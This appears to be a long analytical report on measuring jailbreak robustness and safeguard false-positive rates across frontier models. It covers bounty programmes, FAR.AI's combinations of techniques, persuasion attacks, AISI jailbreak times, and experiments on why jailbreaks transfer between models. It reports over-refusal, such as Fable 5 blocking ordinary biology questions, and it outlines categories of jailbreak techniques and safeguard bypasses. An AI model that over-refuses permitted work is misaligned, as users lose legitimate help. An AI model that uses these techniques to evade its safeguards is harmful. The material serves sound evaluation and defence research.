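The measured rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was 73% lower in the production system than in the oldest system, but the difference could be due to chance. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the oldest system's measured rate of 0.0187, although the overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two systems had the same underlying rate, their 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably for the production system about 15% of the time.

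Pooling the results gives stronger evidence for reading the prompt and response together, which all three newer systems do. Those systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If the true rates were the same, a difference at least this large in the newer systems' favour would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The figures provide almost no evidence about whether the production system is harder to break than the cascade.

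These calculations treat queries as independent trials, which they aren't, so time may be a better unit. The successful attack on the production system took 30 hours to develop. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system, equivalent to about 58 efforts of that length. One success in 58 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 9% per effort, which is much less reassuring than the 0.005 per thousand queries calculated from the same test.

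The four campaigns also differed in ways that could have changed the results. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of protected model mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The changes to the reward programme are harder to dismiss. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic:

- replaced four of the eight questions
- gave testers sample questions with their grading checklists
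- gave them access that didn't use up credits
- raised the top reward and cut rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions.

The samples made testers more efficient, which should raise the success rate. Free access may have encouraged throwaway queries, which would lower it. Smaller rewards for partial successes could have discouraged testers from submitting an attack that worked on only six questions, even though it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The published figures are not enough to determine the net effect.

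Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who used the free access for purposes other than red-teaming. This rule would also exclude a skilled tester who rarely triggered the classifiers.

The results depend even more on who does the testing. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade. Experts outside the programme found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme's result does not rule out success by better-equipped attackers.

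### What a 0.05% flag rate means

To measure the production system's effect on users, Anthropic ran it in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. This is not a false-positive rate, because it includes any harmful queries the system flagged correctly.

If 100 of those 500 flags were real attacks, the false-positive rate would be 0.04%, and 20% of flags would be correct. If 400 were real attacks, the false-positive rate would be 0.01%, and 80% of flags would be correct. The published flag rate is consistent with both cases. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure missed attacks, since a detector that never flagged anything would miss every attack and have a flag rate of zero.

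The ceiling applies to traffic as a whole, not to each kind of user. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than text-reading classifiers did. A biologist could have far more than 0.05% of their queries refused while the overall rate stayed at 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with a much-quoted 0.38% from an earlier report by Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's first classifiers. The 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, whereas Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. Comparing the two suggests that refusals fell by 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so the fall within their study was about a third. The exchange classifier (0.038%) and the cascade (0.036%) both refused less than the production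 system.

Even these four figures are not a controlled comparison, because each system handled traffic from a different period. If fewer people attempted jailbreaks in December than in an earlier month, the flag rate could fall without any improvement in the detector.

Flag rates from different companies may be even less comparable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of an OpenAI safeguard checks whether a conversation concerns biology, while Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's first stage should therefore flag a student's biology homework question and Anthropic's should not, but a flag at either company's first stage doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal.

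### Agreement with another classifier

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 matches 78% of a stronger classifier's flags overall, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues report 94% for high-priority conversations. Both figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not whether the flags are correct.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Claude flags 624 of those 800, or 78%. If Claude misses the other 200, its true detection rate is 62%. If it catches all 200, its true detection rate is 82%, but the comparison counts those 200 correct flags as false positives because the stronger classifier missed them.

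Claude's 94% agreement on serious cases is encouraging, since those cases matter most, but it means that Claude agrees on fewer than 78% of the rest. Agreement may be higher on serious cases because they are more blatant. To estimate how much harm both systems miss, people would have to label a random sample of conversations, including ones that neither system flagged.

Self-assessment has a 1% false-positive rate, which is 20 times the production system's flag rate. That would be very high for a filter that blocks users, but Anthropic can accept it because self-assessment doesn't block anyone. If the stronger classifier flagged one conversation in 1,000, then in a million conversations Claude would flag 780 of the same ones and about 10,000 others, so only about 7% of Claude's flags would match the classifier's.

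### Claude Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, accepting many more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice.

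Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%) of ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The first flag came after an average of 27 turns, in runs that could last 300. For a long task like this, the share of runs flagged doesn't show how much work the model finished before the block.

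A public reward programme tested nearly the same safeguards on Opus 4.8. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones, both for simpler tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its earlier Opus models could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would reflect the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

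The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got further much faster. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole task.

Skill probably explains some of the difference, but so does the definition of success. Participants in the reward programme had to complete a whole task, while the institute's first jailbreak only had to get answers to single questions. The institute warned that its results were interim and did not measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards were relative to others. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat two successes in 100,000 attempts as an expert's chance of success.

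### What the wide margin cost users

Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" in launch week triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, but that the same question got a normal answer days later.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, which dropped it from second place to 94th. The safeguards therefore reduced the model's correct answers to these exam questions by roughly 40%.

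Anthropic's own early figure is much lower. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports it as fewer than 5% of sessions, on average, falling back to the weaker model. The two results are compatible because few sessions consist of graduate-level science. The 5% is also not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because the first counts sessions and the second counts queries. If a session had 20 queries and each had a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions would include at least one fallback.

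Under the original policy, Fable 5 could limit its help with developing frontier language models without telling the user, so users could not count every intervention in the first days. A researcher who got a poor answer had no way to tell whether it came from a false alarm or an ordinary failure of the model. After an outcry, Anthropic decided to make these interventions visible (Willison, 2026).

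### A stricter classifier, then a looser one

Three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the Amazon researchers' method of getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier trained to block that method.

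Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed little because weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a model over a jailbreak that gave attackers almost nothing new, and the repair then caused more false alarms for users during routine coding.

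Anthropic acknowledges that drawback but doesn't quantify it. It also doesn't say how many attempts are behind its claim that the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases. Testers would need about 300 attempts, all blocked, to support that figure with 95% confidence, and more if any succeeded. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

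The biology classifier, by contrast, became less restrictive. On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it on new data generated from those rules. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, because they could serve harmful purposes as well as research.

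Fallbacks could fall by 85% because the classifier raises fewer false alarms, because it misses more harm, or both. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no miss rate. If the new version catches everything the old one rightly caught, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's present standard. Otherwise, part of the drop came from missing requests that the old version rightly flagged.

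A later billing rule shows that Anthropic now has some confidence in this classifier. Anthropic charges customers for requests that its biology, distillation or frontier-model classifiers block before any output, but not for requests that other classifiers block at that stage, according to a support page. The stated reason is that those three categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but the page doesn't give the rates.

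With Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. The company reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Over these months, a user could send the same harmless question to successive versions and get different results, mostly because Anthropic had changed the safety margin.

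### A scale for how serious a jailbreak is

Counts of successful jailbreaks also depend on what a company accepts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied the prompt was a real jailbreak. The industry had no agreed way to settle such disputes, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

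The draft that Anthropic published covers cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 for a finding that is merely informative to CJS-4 for a critical one. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four properties and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
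- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise. They might raise it if a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

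The scale separates properties that an attack success rate combines. A technique that always works but only reveals what any security scanner would find should worry a developer less than an unreliable one that gives experts new abilities. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the bypass in that report would score little or nothing for capability gain.

Capability gain also makes a jailbreak's severity depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious. The same jailbreak, producing the same model behaviour, would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

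This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes jailbreaks harder to track across model versions. A technique that still works perfectly can fall from critical to harmless on the scale just because other companies' models have caught up. When a developer states that a new model has no critical jailbreaks, as Anthropic does for Fable 5.1, readers still don't know how many lesser ones work. Assessors must also judge what attackers could already do, and a developer that scores its own model has an interest in the answer.

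### Traffic that no detector checked

A detector's measured performance applies only to conversations that reach it. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could be as effective as a jailbreak, because a classifier, however accurate, cannot block text that does not reach it.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A software setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing alerted reviewers.

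Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate during a month within this period. Their figure could be accurate for the traffic it covered while millions of other exchanges went unchecked. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, but the Risk Report concedes that an attacker could probably have got hired at one of the vendors.

To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 were deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes.

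Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The review supports that view, but it relied on another detector with its own miss rate. Sonnet 5 read the human messages, and a disguised request can look harmless without the model's answer. Staff could have roughly estimated how much the review missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations in full.

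In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The Next Web quotes the Risk Report's conclusion that the discovery of the longer gap points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

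## Repeat tests of known attacks on successive model versions

Paid red-teaming results are hard to compare across model versions because the testers, rules and rewards keep changing. In a repeat test, researchers run the same attacks on older and newer models and use the same judge throughout. In most of these tests, known attacks worked less often on newer models, but Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were each easier to jailbreak in some respects than the version before.

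### Eleven published methods on twelve models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven published jailbreak methods on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. They wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories such as harassment and violence, and applied every method to every question to get 660 attacks. The attack success rate fell as the models got newer, most clearly within a family. They attribute the decline to better safety training.

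Huang, Zhang and colleagues built all the attacks with older models. Several of the methods normally revise a prompt until it works on the target, but the researchers used only Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini for this step and then sent the finished prompts to all twelve models. The experiment therefore shows how well finished prompts last, but not how well the techniques do. An attacker who ran the same method directly against a newer model might do much better.

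Each method was tested on each model with 60 questions, so a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 32%. The general decline is therefore better evidence than any difference between two consecutive versions.

Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models couldn't follow them, not because they were better at refusing. Many attacks require the model to decode a disguised question or follow a long series of steps, and a weak model fails at this and writes something irrelevant. The judge correctly counts that as a failed attack. If the developer then releases a more capable version with the same safety training, the same attack may start to work because the new model can follow it. A low success rate is evidence of good safeguards only if the model could have completed the task.

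### Old figures and new judges

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also show why success rates from different papers don't form a reliable trend. They labelled 330 responses by hand, leaving out explicit refusals, and compared ten ways of judging them. Their own judge agreed with the human labels 97.27% of the time, and the smaller version they used to compare models agreed 95.15% of the time. Only 73 of the responses were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would have agreed 77.88% of the time.

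The eight judging methods from earlier work were between 29.09% and 80.89% accurate. One detected 98.63% of the successful jailbreaks, but fewer than a quarter of the responses it labelled successful actually were. Another detected only 25.71% of the successful jailbreaks. If a 2023 paper used the first of these methods and a 2026 paper used the second, the measured success rate would fall sharply even if the models were equally vulnerable.

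Upgrading the language model behind a judge can have the same effect. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran the strict method with GPT-5.1, it recognised no successful jailbreaks.

Some of the eleven methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported. These methods tend to rephrase a question or split it up, and the new wording can drift from the original aim. The model then answers a different, often harmless question, and a lenient judge counts that answer as a successful attack. In those cases, part of the apparent decline comes from correcting the original figure.

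### FAR.AI's 67 techniques

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested new combinations of known techniques instead of finished prompts. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums:

- 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, such as a fictional story
- 21 strengthen an attack, such as an appeal to false authority
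- 17 disguise the text, for example by encoding it
- 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random ones and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

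Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each combination on 8 requests and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

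An attempt counted as a success only if the model complied, stayed on topic and gave at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. A combination needed to pass in only one domain to count as "universal", so one that worked for cyberattacks might not work for biological weapons.

This standard is close to Anthropic's threshold for a high-risk jailbreak in its paid programme.

### Hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or none

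The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. The expert's combinations improved on random ones mainly in domains where random ones already did well. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the success rates of random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93.

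Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their software would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists in the pool. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, describes $58 as enough for an attack that extracts harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim. The $58 estimate is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the expert's combinations was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

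The zeros are good evidence that these attacks rarely work on the Claude and GPT models, but they don't rule out successes elsewhere in the pool. Finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 300,000 of 100 million combinations.

### From one version to the next

Timm and colleagues tested two versions of Grok about two weeks apart, using the same attacks and each model's highest reasoning setting. The number of expert combinations that were universal in biology fell from 10 on Grok 4.3 to 0 on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

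One explanation is that the developer strengthened Grok's defences against biological misuse and did little about the rest, but the test cannot show what the developer changed. A single figure for whether Grok "improved" would hide that its safeguards changed in different directions.

The comparison is even less informative about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both scored zero, as did GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newer models could be more resistant, less resistant or no different. To rank them, Timm and colleagues would need attacks that sometimes work.

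A model's name also doesn't fully identify what was tested. FAR.AI ran its attacks on Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method. Its result of zero therefore applies to the July safeguards and may not apply to those that protected the same model in June.

### Patched prompts and surviving techniques

Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of public attacks because they expected the originals to work less well. They argue that developers patch models against widely circulated prompts, but that the underlying techniques still work in new prompts.

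The experiment supports only part of this argument. New versions of public techniques worked on Grok and Gemini, but Timm and colleagues did not test the original prompts, so they have not shown that the originals would have failed.

An earlier FAR.AI test, reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), is a counterexample. A public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. Evidently, an exact prompt keeps working until the developer acts to block it, and some developers don't act.

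Techniques also vary in how widely they work. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random combinations with and without a given technique. Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini across the domains, while others had mixed effects. A technique that still works on one company's model may therefore not raise the success rate on another's.

Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test their safeguards on combinations of techniques as well as on individual prompts, because combined attacks often work better.

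### What the leaderboard could miss

FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand, and the automated judge agreed with 89.0% of the final labels. The judge was strict, missing 23.6% of the true successes but counting only 2.3% of the failures as successes. Under the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75% if those error rates applied equally to every attack.

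In biology, the judge missed 33% of true successes. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that always worked would have a measured success rate of only 67%, below the cut-off for counting as universal. Ten combinations did reach that cut-off on Grok 4.3, so the misses must have been uneven. Still, the fall from ten to zero is less impressive because a small drop in measured success could have pushed all ten below the cut-off.

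Timm and colleagues argue that the successful attacks the judge missed don't affect the comparison between models, because the judge's error rates were similar for Grok and Gemini. That is reasonable for those two models, but harder to check for the Claude and GPT models, because attacks on them rarely succeeded and left few cases for measuring a miss rate. The judge also assessed whether an answer was specific and usable, but not whether it was correct, so the counts don't show how much a jailbreak would help someone build a weapon.

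A bigger limitation is that the test excludes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises a prompt after seeing how the target responds. Timm and colleagues left these out because of their cost, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, which makes them the attacks most likely to change the zeros.

Experts who could adapt their attacks had already jailbroken some of the same models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

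The results for GPT-5.6 were similar. Penligent, a security vendor, reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. In its launch announcement, FAR.AI described its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Its zeros are compatible with AISI's results, because a model can resist 1,500 fixed combinations and still fail against someone who learns from each refusal.

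### A newer Claude model that is easier to persuade

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found that a newer Claude model did worse than an earlier one against an old family of attacks. The study tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybercrime. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models judged the response harmful.

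| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

In one-shot persuasion, an attacking model rewrites the request once to make it more convincing, without access to the target's reply. This worked 33 times on Fable 5 and 597 times on Fable 5.1. Adaptive search was still slightly more effective on Fable 5.1, but it required far more resources.

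Part of the difference between versions comes from how often each model replied. Fable 5 returned an empty reply, which cannot be harmful, in 43.9% of attempts, compared with 23.6% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded 9.74% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.07% on Fable 5.1, a modest gap. Persuasion succeeded 0.69% and 9.50% of the time, respectively, so empty replies explain very little of that increase.

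The change of attacking model is harder to rule out as an explanation. Franco added Fable 5.1 some months after the first tests and used a newer model to write the attacks. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates everywhere, yet the success rate of adaptive search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This drop is evidence against a general advantage, but the newer attacker could still be better at persuasion in particular. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on the attacker's first draft, because the attacker gets no feedback to improve it. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size and says that running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question.

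The increase also varied by subject. For criminal and economic requests, persuasion succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Fable 5 and 15.7% on Fable 5.1. For cybersecurity requests, the rate rose only from zero to 1.2%. Anthropic protects the Fable models with dedicated cybersecurity classifiers, while refusals of fraud requests probably depend more on the model's training. A company could therefore keep its most serious risks under control while its model became easier to persuade on other subjects.

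Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models regardless of how many judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. Fable 5.1 was the weakest when at least three had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was the weakest when one or two were enough. In the study's first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), three judges decided by majority vote, and the strongest attack succeeded on about 11% of requests to Opus 4.8. With the stricter panel, the figure for the same model was 8.52%.

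### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures how long its experts take to find any universal jailbreak, whether the technique is old or new. This avoids a weakness of fixed attack sets, which can make a model look safe only because their prompts are outdated. However, the result depends on the testers' skill.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. An expert jailbroke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known attack. The second required a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas.

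The report doesn't name the systems or their developers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as "between model generations", which could suggest two versions of the same product. But jailbreak times also vary widely between developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's testing team, describes recent models from different companies that took about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. If AISI's two systems came from different companies, much of the 40-fold increase could reflect the choice of company.

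The two times also measure somewhat different work. The ten minutes covered finding and applying an existing attack, while the seven hours included inventing one. If someone published the new attack, the next attacker might need only minutes to use it, until the developer patched it. But Davies says AISI's testers have developed more sophisticated methods as defences have improved, so with their earlier methods they might have needed more than seven hours.

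AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. Safeguards have also improved unevenly within single models. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

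Greater capability alone does not make newer models safer. AISI compared models' robustness to attacks from a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the large gains to companies' work on safeguards, which fits the contrast between Grok's results in biology and in other domains. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

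### Models released since July

FAR.AI's July report covers only models released by the middle of that month, though the organisation promised to update the leaderboard. More recent results come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports tests of 54 models against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes a falling attack success rate less likely to mean that a model has learned the test prompts.

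The newest models in the tracker still fail some of the time:

| Model | Chemical: success per attempt | Biological: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures can't be used to extend FAR.AI's series, because Gray Swan reports how often a single attempt succeeds, while FAR.AI counts combinations that work on at least 75% of requests. Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% could come from a few attacks that nearly always work or from many that occasionally work, and only the attacks that nearly always work would be universal jailbreaks.

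Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people can invent new attacks. In November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which got a model to break its rules. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what either a typical user or a skilled attacker could achieve.

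Grok may have improved since FAR.AI tested it. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), by the company F5, reports that Grok 4.5 entered F5's security ranking in last place and Claude Fable 5 entered in first. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, lists Grok 4.7 High in third place with a score of 93.31, compared with 98.00 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. A model's rank depends partly on which other models are ranked, so running FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations on Grok 4.7 would be a better test of whether the attacks that worked on Grok 4.5 still work.

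## Controlled experiments on why a jailbreak works on more than one model

Tests on commercial models can show that an old jailbreak still works on a new version, but they rarely show why. The new version may have a new base model (one pretrained to predict text but not yet given safety training), new safety training and new detectors, all at once. With open models, researchers can change one of the three and hold the others fixed.

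### Four explanations

The oldest explanation is that safety training doesn't generalise far enough. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in *Jailbroken* (2023) that a model learns to handle many more kinds of text in pretraining than its safety training covers. The model may then answer a harmful request written in a kind of text that safety training missed, and the same jailbreak works on two models if their safety training has the same gap.

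A jailbreak may also work on more than one model because the models represent text in similar ways internally. If two models compute similar activations for a prompt, wording that hides the harm from one will probably hide it from the other. A third possible explanation is that developers train on much of the same web text. Some weaknesses, however, may be accidents of a single training run. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so a second run on the same data could produce a model with different weaknesses.

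The explanations predict different things when a developer replaces a model:

| Explanation | Old jailbreaks after new safety training on the same base model | Old jailbreaks after a new pretraining run with the same data and safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in safety training | Some stop working, depending on the new examples | Mostly keep working |
| Similar representations | Keep working if the representations stay similar | Keep working if the representations stay similar |
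| Shared pretraining data | Keep working | Keep working |
| Accidents of one run | Keep working | Many stop working, and others start to work |

These explanations can all be partly true. Shared data could be the reason that two models have similar representations, for example. (People also copy jailbreaks from one another, but that affects how often an attack appears, not whether it works.)

### Strong jailbreaks and similar models

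Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied representations in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

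They define a jailbreak's strength as the average of the ten scores and its success as the highest. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8. Success is a lenient measure because a jailbreak only has to work once in ten tries.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the last token of each instruction, in a layer about four-fifths of the way through the model. For every instruction, they then listed the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

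similarity = neighbour pairs that appear in both models / neighbour pairs that appear in either.

If the two lists for every instruction have 60 entries in common, the similarity is 60 / 140, or 0.43. The measure compares only neighbours, so two models can be very similar even if the activations of one are a rotated version of the other's. Using harmless instructions prevents the measure from simply detecting that both models refuse the same requests.

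For each pair of models, they used AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on the other. Here, AUROC is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that fails on the second. They averaged the results for the two directions.

No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that group has only six models (15 distinct pairs), and three of them are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The main text shows the relationship in a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient, so the evidence is better for the direction of the effect than for its size.

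The AUROC can also be high when few jailbreaks transfer. If only 1% of the prompts work on the second model, and those are the strongest 1% on the first model, the AUROC is a perfect 1.

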